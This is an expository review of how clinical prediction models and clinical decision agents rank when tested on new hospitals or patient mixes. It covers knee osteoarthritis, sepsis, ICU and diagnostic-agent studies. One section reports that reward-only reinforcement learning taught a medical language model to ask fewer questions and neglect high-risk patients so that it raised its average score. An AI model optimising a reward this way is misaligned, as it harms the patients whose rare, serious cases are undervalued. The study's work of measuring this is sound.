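Tiulpin and colleagues compared several methods for predicting the progression of knee osteoarthritis, training them on 4,928 knees from OAI and testing them on 3,918 knees from MOST. They counted a knee as progressing if it was replaced or if its standard X-ray grade rose, excluding rises from 0 to 1. In OAI, 1,331 knees (27%) progressed. The paper gives the share in MOST as 47%, but this appears to be a slip, because its count of 1,501 progressors out of 3,918 knees comes to 38%.

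The table shows the results on MOST. "Clinical data" means age, sex, body-mass index, symptoms, and past injury and surgery.

| Method | AUROC | Average precision | AUROC, knees at grade 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, clinical data and X-ray grade | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Image network and clinical data | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Image network alone | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Boosted trees on clinical data and X-ray grade | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
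| Logistic regression on clinical data and X-ray grade | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The methods rank in the same order for knees with little or no visible disease as for all knees. The difference between the last two rows may partly reflect missing data, since the researchers had to replace missing values with averages for the regression but not for the boosted trees.

The main paper does not give a matching table for OAI, so the full rankings in the two cohorts cannot be compared. It does report that, in OAI, the leading method beat every boosted-tree model that used joint-space measurements. The leading method therefore did well in both cohorts, but this result does not show whether the methods below it kept the same order.

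The image network's AUROC was 0.79 on the new cohort, compared with 0.76 in cross-validation on OAI. Case mix may explain part of the difference. Tiulpin and colleagues report the grades at the first visit in their preprint.

| X-ray grade at first visit | OAI, non-progressors | OAI, progressors | MOST, non-progressors | MOST, progressors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 20% | 64% | 21% |
| 1 | 20% | 35% | 14% | 26% |
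| 2 | 16% | 26% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 5% | 19% | 9% | 27% |

More of the progressors in MOST than in OAI already had grade 3, and more of the non-progressors had grade 0. Ranking knees by grade alone gives an AUROC of 0.71 in OAI and 0.73 in MOST, so MOST was a slightly easier test. The researchers also averaged five networks for the MOST test, which usually improves results.

The different mix of grades explains little of the higher progression rate in MOST. If MOST knees at each grade had progressed as often as OAI knees at that grade, 28% would have progressed instead of 38%. At grade 2, 38% of OAI knees and 55% of MOST knees progressed. Risks estimated from OAI grades would therefore be too low for MOST. AUROC and average precision do not measure that error, and they do not show which method would make the best decisions in MOST at a threshold chosen in OAI.

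The 2025 review *Machine learning models for clinical and structural knee osteoarthritis prediction* still lists a lack of external validation across diverse populations as an obstacle to using such models.

### Early-warning scores at seven hospital campuses

Hospitals use early-warning scores to identify ward patients who may soon need intensive care. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six of these scores on 362,926 admissions to the seven campuses of the Yale New Haven Health System. The outcome was death on a ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of a score.

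Three of the six scores are commercial: eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index. The others are simple point systems, including the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can calculate by hand. The table gives AUROCs for four of the six scores, with campuses ordered by how often ward patients moved to intensive care.

| Campus | Moved to intensive care | eCART | Rothman | NEWS | Epic |
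|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.3% | 0.931 | 0.881 | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| E | 2.9% | 0.885 | 0.813 | 0.831 | 0.800 |
| A | 3.3% | 0.903 | 0.852 | 0.848 | 0.836 |
| G | 4.1% | 0.894 | 0.834 | 0.828 | 0.814 |
| C | 4.5% | 0.881 | 0.796 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| D | 5.1% | 0.871 | 0.792 | 0.798 | 0.773 |
| F | 5.5% | 0.866 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.727 |

eCART ranked first everywhere, by at least 0.05. The places below it changed. The Rothman Index was ahead of NEWS at campuses A, B and G, and behind it at D, E and F. Its leads were small enough to be chance, but its deficit of 0.038 at F probably was not. Campus F had the oldest patients and the highest death rate, so a hospital like it would be better served by the free score, whatever the order at B.

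AUROCs were generally lower at campuses where more patients moved to intensive care, so the patients must have differed in more than their rate of deterioration. At campuses with many seriously ill patients, those who deteriorate may be harder to distinguish from the rest. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the data cover only seven campuses, all in one health system.

At thresholds that caught about half of the deteriorations, PPV was 17.3% for eCART, 9.5% for NEWS and 6.3% for the Epic index. Developers of eCART co-wrote the study, and one listed affiliation is AgileMD, the company behind eCART. The study team calculated eCART and NEWS scores retrospectively from records, whereas staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores during care. If staff acted on those scores and prevented some deteriorations, the scores would look less accurate than they were. An independent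 team should repeat the comparison, although a lead of 0.05 at every campus is unlikely to come from such effects alone.

NEWS beat the Epic index at all seven campuses, but the Epic index appeared to do better in two earlier studies, at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University. Edelson and colleagues point out that those studies defined deterioration differently. Vanderbilt's definition included calls to the rapid response team, and staff who could see the Epic score may have called the team because of it. The change in definition could therefore have reversed the ranking even if the patients were similar.

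### The Epic sepsis model and its successor

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that individual outside results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The gap was smaller for Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, for which the company reported 0.73 and the meta-analysis found 0.70.

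Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted trees instead of a regression, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The figures below are for version 2.

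| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every threshold, as Epic would have predicted. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2's AUROCs were close to or above Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

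But the comparison favoured version 2 in several ways. All four health systems had tuned it on their own patients, so the results don't measure how well it performs untuned. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) shows that it was also trained on the same definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used to score it. That definition requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. Doctors were receiving version 2's alerts during the study, so an alert could prompt the orders that made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

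The differences between sites resemble the example of fast and slow progressors. Sepsis that begins in the community is probably easier to predict than sepsis that develops in hospital, and version 2 did better where more cases began in the emergency department. Michigan and Oregon, whose data came only from large referral centres, had more of the harder cases. Even after local tuning, the threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across health systems, so one system could not safely copy another's.

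### What recalibration can repair

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues conclude from this kind of variation that no prediction model is ever finally validated. Good performance at ten hospitals does not guarantee good performance at another. One of their examples is a model that predicts death from COVID-19, tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. In a new cohort, its AUROC could be expected to fall between 0.63 and 0.87, and its ratio of actual to predicted deaths between 0.23 and 1.89.

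Other evidence is more reassuring about discrimination. The same authors describe models of kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals whose AUROCs stayed near 0.75 for nine years while their predicted risks became steadily too high. Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in England in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*. They rebuilt an existing model of death within five years of diagnosis using patients diagnosed between 2004 and 2012, then tested it on patients diagnosed later. The AUROC was 0.79 or 0.80 in every test, including those confined to London and the North East. Calibration varied more, and in the worst case the actual odds of death differed from the predicted odds by a factor of about 1.6. Adjusting the model's intercept, which shifts every patient's log odds by the same amount, generally removed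 most of the average error.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the stable AUROCs come from later patients in the same health system or national database, while the widest variation comes from tests in different countries and types of hospital. For example, the AUROC of EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 over a decade in Britain and Ireland but ranged from 0.48 to 0.90 across 94 published validations.

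Recalibration removed much of the harm that the Tufts team found. Adjusting the intercept raised the share of evaluations that were harmless at all three thresholds from 17% to 40%, and rescaling the predictions as well raised it to 66%. The remaining third were still harmful at one or more thresholds, and re-estimating every coefficient on the new patients did not reduce that share. Some models probably used predictors that were too weak to support decisions far from the average risk. The section on checks before deployment covers the recalibration procedure and the dispute over whether every hospital needs its own validation.

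Recalibration helps most in choosing between methods when they still rank in the same order by AUROC and only the thresholds are wrong, as may have happened at the third hospital in the PhysioNet challenge. It would not restore Method E's lead at the clinic, because E gives many slow progressors low scores and recalibration doesn't change the order of the scores. The clinic could lower E's threshold to catch more slow progressors, but it would also flag more patients who never get worse.

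## Benchmarks that retrain the same methods at several hospitals

A clinic with enough patients could retrain Method E on their records instead of lowering the method's threshold. This would keep the learning method (the inputs, the type of model and the training procedure) but replace the model trained on the hospital's data. Benchmarks that retrain every method at every hospital are evidence only about which learning method to use, so they can help a clinic that trains its own software. A clinic that buys finished software also needs evidence about which trained model will work best on its patients.

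In *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models*, Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase (2025) use synthetic experiments to show that confusing the evaluation of methods with the evaluation of models can reverse rankings. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) similarly distinguished evaluating a learning algorithm from evaluating a possible application.

### Twelve methods at two hospitals

*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that rankings of learning methods can be stable. Pollet and McDermott used AI coding agents, with human review, to re-implement 12 algorithms for health records under one interface. They trained each algorithm separately on MIMIC-IV, which holds the records of 364,627 patients from a Boston hospital, and on NWICU, which holds the records of 25,923 patients from Northwestern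 in Illinois. They then measured each trained model's AUROC on held-out patients from the same dataset.

The two datasets and two kinds of task, clinical and generated, made four settings. Each dataset had ten clinical tasks, such as predicting acute kidney injury within 48 hours or death within 90 days of discharge. It also had ten generated tasks, for which the model predicts whether a randomly chosen event will occur within a randomly chosen time, such as a serum chloride test in the next 180 days.

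To compare two settings, Pollet and McDermott average each method's AUROC over the ten tasks in each setting. The twelve methods form 66 pairs, and agreement is the share of pairs in which the same method has the higher average in both settings. Two random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average.

| Settings compared | Pairs in the same order | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tasks, MIMIC-IV and NWICU | 61 of 66 | 92% |
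| MIMIC-IV, generated and clinical tasks | 60 of 66 | 91% |
| Clinical tasks, MIMIC-IV and NWICU | 59 of 66 | 89% |
| MIMIC-IV clinical and NWICU generated tasks | 57 of 66 | 86% |
| MIMIC-IV generated and NWICU clinical tasks | 53 of 66 | 80% |
| NWICU, generated and clinical tasks | 50 of 66 | 76% |

All six figures are higher than expected by chance. The lowest is for two sets of tasks at the same hospital, so the order of the methods changed most without a change of hospital.

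MEDS-Tab-large ranked first in every setting, and the same three methods always took the last three places. MEDS-Tab-large trains boosted trees on a summary of each patient's record, which has almost six million features in MIMIC-IV. On the generated MIMIC-IV tasks, its lead over MOTOR-FT, a pretrained neural network, was negligible, with both averaging 0.9514. But it ranked first on 18 of the 20 clinical tasks, so a hospital that plans to train its own model has good reason to try it first.

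The order of the methods in between was less stable. Without those three methods and the two best on clinical tasks, seven methods remain, which form 21 pairs. The clinical rankings at the two hospitals agree on 14 of those pairs. The clinical and generated rankings at NWICU agree on only six, and a method called RETAIN moves from ninth place overall to third.

Averages over ten tasks can also hide reversals on single tasks. Pollet and McDermott count a reversal when two methods' order on one task is the opposite of their order by average AUROC in that setting. Each setting has 660 comparisons, from ten tasks and 66 pairs of methods. Reversals made up 15.2% of comparisons on clinical tasks at MIMIC-IV and 16.7% at NWICU, compared with 8.3% and 10.9% on generated tasks.

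BEHRT had the lowest average on the clinical MIMIC-IV tasks but came fifth at predicting death within 90 days of discharge, with an AUROC of 0.907. Its AUROC for circulatory failure within eight hours was 0.424, worse than guessing. BEHRT relies on information that doctors record infrequently, such as diagnoses. This information is probably more useful for forecasting months ahead than hours.

Some of the reversals must be due to chance. Only 45 of the test cases had circulatory failure, and Pollet and McDermott estimate that an AUROC based on 40 positive cases can have a standard error of nearly 0.08. The training was also not repeated with different random seeds.

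### Reversals and the outcome rate

The published tables allow a rough test of whether the number of reversals varies with the outcome rate. Three clinical outcomes in MIMIC-IV had rates of about 5%, and they had 7, 11 and 16 reversed pairs out of 66. The most common outcome, at 71%, had 10. The rank correlation between outcome rate and number of reversals is 0.31 for clinical tasks at MIMIC-IV and about zero at NWICU. For generated tasks, it is about zero at MIMIC-IV and 0.68 at NWICU. However, the more common NWICU outcomes also tended to have longer prediction times, and ten tasks are too few to separate the effect of outcome rate from that of prediction time.

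A closer test is to count how many pairs of methods change order from one hospital to the other on the six clinical outcomes that Pollet and McDermott matched between the datasets.

| Outcome | Rate, MIMIC-IV | Rate, NWICU | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood sodium | 9.4% | 9.3% | 12 of 66 |
| Low platelet count | 5.2% | 7.2% | 10 of 66 |
| High white cell count | 13.4% | 16.3% | 15 of 66 |
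| Readmission within 30 days | 20.9% | 29.2% | 8 of 66 |
| Death within 90 days of discharge | 5.1% | 6.7% | 21 of 66 |
| Discharge within 7 days | 70.7% | 59.9% | 13 of 66 |

Low sodium was equally common at the two hospitals, yet 12 pairs of methods changed order. Readmission was 8 percentage points more common at NWICU and had the fewest changes. These results don't suggest that the outcome rate drives the reversals, but the test is weak because all the gaps in outcome rate are smaller than the one between 27% and 47%. The study also ranks methods only by AUROC, which doesn't change when only prevalence shifts, so it could not have detected a reversal in accuracy or expected cost.

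Retraining gives the outcome rate another way to affect AUROC, because a rarer outcome leaves fewer positive cases to learn from, as does a smaller dataset. At predicting low platelets, MOTOR-FT narrowly beat ICU-XGBoost, which uses boosted trees with a short list of clinical inputs, in MIMIC-IV (AUROC 0.912 to 0.907) but lost to it at NWICU (0.692 to 0.902). MOTOR-FT first learns general patterns from the whole dataset, so part of its drop may be due to NWICU's smaller size (51 million recorded events, compared with 881 million in MIMIC-IV).

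How far ahead a model predicts may matter too. MOTOR-FT learns to estimate the time until various events, while MEDS-EIC-AR, another pretrained network, learns to predict the next event. On the generated NWICU tasks, MOTOR-FT did better relative to MEDS-EIC-AR as the prediction time grew (a rank correlation of 0.80). On MIMIC-IV the correlation was 0.48, which could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, two clinics that follow patients for different lengths of time could need different learning methods even if both retrain.

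### Carrying trained models between intensive care units

Fewer studies rank several trained models at another hospital without retraining them. *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (2023) retrains its methods on four intensive-care datasets, but it tests models trained on one dataset against the others for only one type of network.

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested both retraining and transfer. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care data, using two sets of inputs. The smaller set described how measurements such as heart rate changed over time, and the larger one added how often and when staff had taken them. Pike trained models on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital and tested them on later patients there and on patients from 204 other American hospitals in the eICU database.

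The larger set did better on the later Boston patients, cutting log loss by 0.0056. On the eICU patients it gave no clear benefit (log loss rose by 0.0011, 95% interval −0.0009 to 0.0036). When Pike gave every eICU hospital equal weight, it did slightly worse than the smaller set. But when he retrained on eICU data, the larger set was better again. These differences are small, and death rates are unlikely to explain them, since 12.9% of the training patients died, compared with 13.7% and 12.3% in the two test groups. Local measurement habits are a more likely cause. When Pike tested models trained on eICU's many hospitals on Boston patients, the larger set still did better, even after he cut the training data to 7,762 patients.

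In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) found a much larger change in ranking. They trained three types of neural network on each of four datasets: MIMIC-IV, eICU, AUMCdb from the Netherlands and HiRID from Switzerland. They then tested every network on all four. The table gives AUROCs for predicting acute kidney injury within six hours, and the share of stays that included one.

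| Network | Trained and tested at MIMIC-IV (42%) | Moved from MIMIC-IV to AUMCdb (19%) | Moved from MIMIC-IV to HiRID (23%) | Trained and tested at HiRID (23%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.824 |
| Gated recurrent | 0.876 | 0.884 | 0.709 | 0.826 |
| Transformer | 0.780 | 0.815 | 0.735 | 0.803 |

Of the three networks, the transformer ranked last on all four datasets when trained and tested on the same one, but first when trained on any of the other three datasets and tested on HiRID. If HiRID's hospital had chosen a network to import using a benchmark that only retrained them, it would therefore have chosen the one that performed worst there. The standard errors for the networks moved from MIMIC-IV to HiRID are at most 0.006, so chance is unlikely to explain their ranking.

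The rate of kidney injury does not explain the reversal either, because AUMCdb's rate is further from MIMIC-IV's than HiRID's is, yet the order stayed the same at AUMCdb. One possible cause is the way urine output was recorded, since low urine output is part of the definition of kidney injury. HiRID records it as a rate, whereas Rockenschaub and colleagues had to calculate the rate from volumes in the other datasets. The reversal was specific to kidney injury. For deaths in intensive care, the transformer from MIMIC-IV came last at HiRID too.

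Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five training algorithms designed to help models work at new hospitals, but none was consistently better than ordinary training. When they tested kidney injury models at HiRID after training on the other three datasets, the AUROC was 0.754 with one of the algorithms, VREx, and 0.683 with ordinary training. VREx did worse than ordinary training at each of the other datasets, including eICU, where its AUROC was 0.656 compared with 0.804.

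A model's score at a new hospital can be misleading without a locally trained model for comparison. A gated recurrent network trained on eICU data to predict sepsis scored 0.741 on eICU and 0.764 on MIMIC-IV, so it appeared to transfer perfectly. But the same type of network trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.816 there. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend training a local model for comparison where there are enough patients.

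Models trained elsewhere sometimes outperform those trained locally. At AUMCdb, the convolutional network trained on MIMIC-IV predicted kidney injury better than the one trained locally (0.907 versus 0.887), perhaps because MIMIC-IV had more than three times as many stays. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, had earlier found that a model trained across many eICU hospitals performed well at others, even compared with models retrained locally.

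Some models perform much worse when moved to a different database. *A Multidatabase ExTRaction PipEline (METRE) for Facile Cross Validation in Critical Care* (2023) reports that AUROC fell by up to 0.322 when a model of acute respiratory failure moved from eICU to MIMIC-IV.

A hospital with limited data can also fine-tune another hospital's model by continuing its training on local patients. In *ICare-DT* (2026), early models trained on eICU predicted death in MIMIC-III, an older Boston dataset, with AUROCs of 0.762 to 0.808 before fine-tuning, and improved as the share of local data grew. The choice of starting model also matters. *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares candidates for a cardiovascular intensive care unit and starts from the medical unit's model, which had an AUPRC of 0.593 in the cardiovascular unit before fine-tuning,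 compared with 0.563 for a surgical unit's model.

### Accuracy on the line

Machine-learning researchers have studied more generally whether a ranking in one setting predicts the ranking in another. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models' accuracy on data similar to their training data and on data that differed from it, mostly images. The two accuracies had a strong linear correlation, but it was weaker in some cases, including Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

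*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy on data like the training data and accuracy on shifted data negative. A flexible model can fit wrongly labelled patients by using details unrelated to the disease, which reduces its accuracy more where those details differ. Hospital records often have both problems. For example, Rockenschaub and colleagues had to infer suspected infection in eICU and HiRID from antibiotic treatment alone, because reliable laboratory cultures were not available.

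Recent work on language models also finds that rankings are more stable than scores. *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* reports that scores fell from 93.9% to 77.8% between two versions of a software-engineering test, while the models kept their order. The PhysioNet sepsis algorithms likewise kept nearly the same order by AUROC at the third hospital, but their order by utility changed.

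As in the PhysioNet challenge, similar methods can change order even when the correlation across many methods is high. Suppose methods' accuracies on a held-out split have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and accuracy at a new hospital equals held-out accuracy plus an independent deviation with a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation between the two accuracies is 0.98, but two methods that are 1 point apart on the held-out split will switch order at the new hospital about 36% of the time.

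## Clinical decision agents tested on a second cohort

Clinical decision agents choose which tests to run and when to stop, and the best choice at each step depends partly on how common progression is. If the progression rate changes, an agent's usual sequence of actions can therefore become wrong, even if it reads each test result as accurately as before.

### The cheapest policy at three progression rates

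Suppose that missing a progressor costs 10, treating someone who would not have progressed costs 3, and a scan costs 1. The scan has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and treating a progressor adds no cost. An agent could wait and treat nobody, scan everyone and treat those with a positive result, or treat everyone without scanning. At a progression rate of π, the expected costs per patient are:

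waiting = 10π

scanning first = 1 + 0.1 × 10π + 0.1 × 3(1 − π)

treating everyone = 3(1 − π)

| Progression rate | Waiting | Scanning first | Treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (a general practice) | **1.00** | 1.37 | 2.70 |
| 27% (the hospital) | 2.70 | **1.49** | 2.19 |
| 47% (the clinic) | 4.70 | 1.63 | **1.59** |

These are straight lines in π, so they cross in the same way as the costs of two fixed methods. Scanning has the lowest expected cost when π is between 14% and 46%. Outside that range, a scan still improves decisions, but by less than it costs. At the clinic, a free scan would cut the expected cost from 1.59 to 0.63, a saving of 0.96, which is just less than the cost of the scan.

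The same limits apply to deciding when to stop scanning. If the progression rate is between 14% and 46%, one scan moves a patient's risk either above 59% or below 9%, so a second scan would cost more than it saved.

An agent trained to minimise average cost at the clinic may learn to treat everyone without scanning. At the hospital, this policy costs 2.19 per patient instead of 1.49. An agent trained at the general practice may learn to wait, and at the clinic waiting costs about three times as much as treating everyone. The scanning policy is the safest of the three to move between sites, because at these rates it never costs more than 0.37 above the lowest-cost policy.

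A clinic that installs an ordinary prediction method can often adjust the method's threshold for the new progression rate. That doesn't help with an agent that has learned not to scan, because there are no scan results to apply a new threshold to. Measuring accuracy would also miss the problem. Scanning first is right for 90% of patients at every rate, yet at the clinic it costs slightly more than treating everyone, which is right for only 47%.

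### What training rewards when emergencies are rare

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) studied what agents learn in three simulated tasks. In one, the agent decides whether to renew a prescription. In another, it chooses between routine, intermediate and emergency care for chest or abdominal pain. In the third, it sets the intensity of blood-thinning treatment, weighing the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding. In each task, the agent starts with an incomplete case and asks for one finding at a time before choosing an action. Its score is the value of that action for the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 for each question.

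Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, so they could calculate the best possible strategy, which they call the exact adaptive oracle. It chooses each question according to how the answer could change the decision, and stops when no question would improve the decision enough to justify asking it. They compared it with the best fixed action, the one that scores highest on average when the agent asks nothing. The oracle scored 0.161 higher per case in the pain task and 0.075 higher in the dosing task.

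They recommend checking this gap before training, because an agent can gain little from asking questions when the gap is small. But the gap depends on the mix of patients, so training an agent for the same task may be worthwhile at one site and not at another. In the scanning example, the gap is 0.70 at the hospital but zero at the general practice and the clinic, where a fixed action is already the best policy.

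They then trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model, by reinforcement learning. The model attempted each case eight times, and training made it more likely to repeat the attempts that scored better than the others. In the pain task, rewarding only the final score raised the average score over three training runs from 0.251 to 0.285 but lowered the score on high-risk cases from 0.160 to 0.098. The number of questions the model asked also fell from 2.5 to 1.8, further below the oracle's average of about 3.9.

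Giving extra credit during training for questions that reduced uncertainty worked better than outcome-only training. The average score rose to 0.313, and the high-risk score was 0.157, about the same as before training. The high-risk figures are illustrative, because only 2 of the 60 test cases were high-risk. The 35 moderate cases are better evidence. Murphy and Saenz found that at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the oracle's score in 38% of these cases with outcome-only training and in 67% with the extra credit.

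Outcome-only reinforcement learning did clearer harm in the prescription task. After learning from worked examples, the model scored 0.318 on average and 0.195 on high-risk cases. This further training raised the average to 0.431 but cut the high-risk score to 0.032, and the model asked fewer than half as many questions as before. Most cases were not high-risk, so asking fewer questions raised the average score.

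In the dosing task, outcome-only training improved the score for patients at high risk of clots from 0.396 to 0.627. But the model asked only one question in 91% of attempts, and Murphy and Saenz attribute the improvement to aggressive treatment, not better assessment. Aggressive treatment would probably do worse in a population with more patients at risk of bleeding. Extra credit for asking questions brought the number asked close to the oracle's but did not raise the average score, perhaps because there was little to gain in this task.

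The study drew its training and test cases from the same simulator with the same mix of risks, so it did not test a shifted cohort. However, its scores by risk group can be used to calculate what a shift could do. In one experiment, the starting model had learned from examples with 70% of the high-risk cases removed. Murphy and Saenz tried to repair it with two kinds of reinforcement learning, one that gave credit for useful questions and one that trained questioning and the final decision separately. They tested all three models on 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk. The last column below shows the averages recalculated for a cohort in which 27% of cases are high-risk.

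| Model | High-risk cases | Other cases | Average, 7% high-risk | Average, 27% high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.285 | 0.384 | 0.337 | 0.203 |
| Credit for useful questions | 0.092 | 0.247 | 0.236 | 0.205 |
| Separate training | 0.040 | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.238 |

The starting model ranks first in the original mix, but separate training overtakes it once more than about 18% of cases are high-risk. The calculation assumes each model handles a given kind of patient as before and the other cases keep their mix of benign and moderate conditions. The 18% is a rough estimate because it is based on 14 high-risk cases and one training run per method. Still, when a benchmark includes few emergencies, a model's failures on them have little effect on its score, so a hospital that sees more emergencies may need a different model.

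### Disease mix and the ranking of diagnostic agents

For agents that choose among many diagnoses, the share of patients with each disease can matter in the same way as a progression rate. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* to show this with real patient records. They tested their agent, Decision2Care, on 546 emergency admissions for 12 diseases at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC records.

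In Decision2Care, a typed decision model, usually Jev, scores the options. A separate program with fixed rules then carries out the most probable action, and orders a test if the model's probability that the test is needed is at least 50%. The model's input includes the patient's history, sex and findings, but not how common each disease is at the hospital.

Bao and colleagues compared Decision2Care with MIRA-v2, an agent that writes its reasoning and requests as text. They ran MIRA-v2 with three language models, and also ran Decision2Care with two alternatives to Jev. The table separates cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, from the other diseases. The last column is calculated from the first two and the number of patients.

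| Agent | All 546 admissions | 129 with cholecystitis | 417 with other diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA-v2, Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 91.0% | 91.9% |
| MIRA-v2, GLM-5 | 89.9% | 85.7% | 91.2% |
| Decision2Care, Qwen3.8 | 87.2% | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Decision2Care, Jev | 86.5% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| MIRA-v2, GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 81.2% | 87.6% |
| Decision2Care, PPLX | 85.9% | 80.6% | 87.5% |

When patients with cholecystitis are left out, the two leading agents remain the top two, but Decision2Care with Qwen3.8 falls from third place to last. If each agent's accuracy stayed the same within each group, those with cholecystitis and those without, the Jev version would rank above the Qwen3.8 version at any hospital where fewer than about 18% of these patients had cholecystitis, compared with 24% in this cohort. The differences among the lower four agents are small, and on all 546 admissions Bao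 and colleagues found no significant difference between the Jev version and any of the other three.

The paper's own comparison of Decision2Care with four physicians adjusts for disease mix. In an earlier study, the physicians correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 admissions. Decision2Care correctly diagnosed 87.3% of the 437 admissions from the same benchmark, or 84.6% when its results are weighted to match the mix of diseases in the physicians' cases.

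A leaderboard has predictive validity if its order predicts how the same agents will rank on other patients. The Boston data allow a small test of this, because 437 admissions came from an existing benchmark and Bao and colleagues added 109 more, covering five additional diseases.

| Agent | Existing benchmark | Added diseases |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA-v2, Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.8% | 87.3% |
| MIRA-v2, GLM-5 | 90.8% | 86.4% |
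| Decision2Care, Jev | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| MIRA-v2, GPT-OSS-120B | 86.5% | 84.4% |

Five of the six pairs of agents keep their order, and the rank correlation is 0.8, but four agents placed in random order would agree at least this well one time in six. All the patients also came from one hospital. A convincing test would need many more agents and a second site.

Disease mix also affects how much work an agent leaves to doctors. Decision2Care gives a confidence for each diagnosis, and with a cut-off of 0.70 it kept 269 of the 546 cases and sent the rest for review. It was right in 98.5% of the cases it kept. Nearly half of the kept cases were appendicitis, and it diagnosed all of those correctly. Without the appendicitis patients, it would have kept 35% of cases instead of 49%, with an accuracy of 97.1%. A hospital that sees little appendicitis should therefore expect to review a larger share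 of the agent's cases.

Evaluating agents on past records has a further limitation, because a record contains results only for the tests that doctors ordered. The record held a report for 72% of the CT scans that Decision2Care requested, 63% of the ultrasounds and 15% of the MRIs. An agent gets no result from a test the doctors didn't order, so the comparison favours agents that order tests much as Beth Israel's doctors do. The same agents could rank differently at a hospital where doctors order different tests. MIRA-v2 may have had a further disadvantage, because it had to question a simulated patient while Decision2Care received the written history.

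### Agents carried to other patients

Bao and colleagues tested one part of Decision2Care on data from a second hospital, Stanford Health Care. They used the agent unchanged to predict deaths among emergency patients in a dataset called INSPECT. The table gives the results for death within 30 days, predicted eight hours after arrival.

| Patients | Deaths | Death rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism, MIMIC-III | 26 of 209 | 12.4% | 0.779 |
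| Pulmonary embolism, MIMIC-IV | 21 of 405 | 5.2% | 0.777 |
| Pulmonary embolism, Stanford | 41 of 555 | 7.4% | 0.813 |
| Pneumonia, MIMIC-III | 68 of 344 | 19.8% | 0.737 |
| Pneumonia, MIMIC-IV | 56 of 770 | 7.3% | 0.875 |
| Pneumonia, Stanford | 6 of 78 | 7.7% | 0.770 |

For pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, the agent ranked patients about as well at Stanford as in Boston. This is encouraging because the Stanford records lacked presenting history and clinical notes. The pneumonia result is much less certain because there were only six deaths. The largest difference for pneumonia is between the two Boston datasets, so results can vary a good deal even within one hospital.

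Bao and colleagues compared the agent's Stanford results only with its Boston results. They tested no other method at Stanford, so the study cannot show whether the agent would keep its rank there. They also did not test its diagnoses or treatment choices there. They acknowledge that a hospital would need to check the agent's confidence on its own patients and set its own thresholds, which AUROC does not assess.

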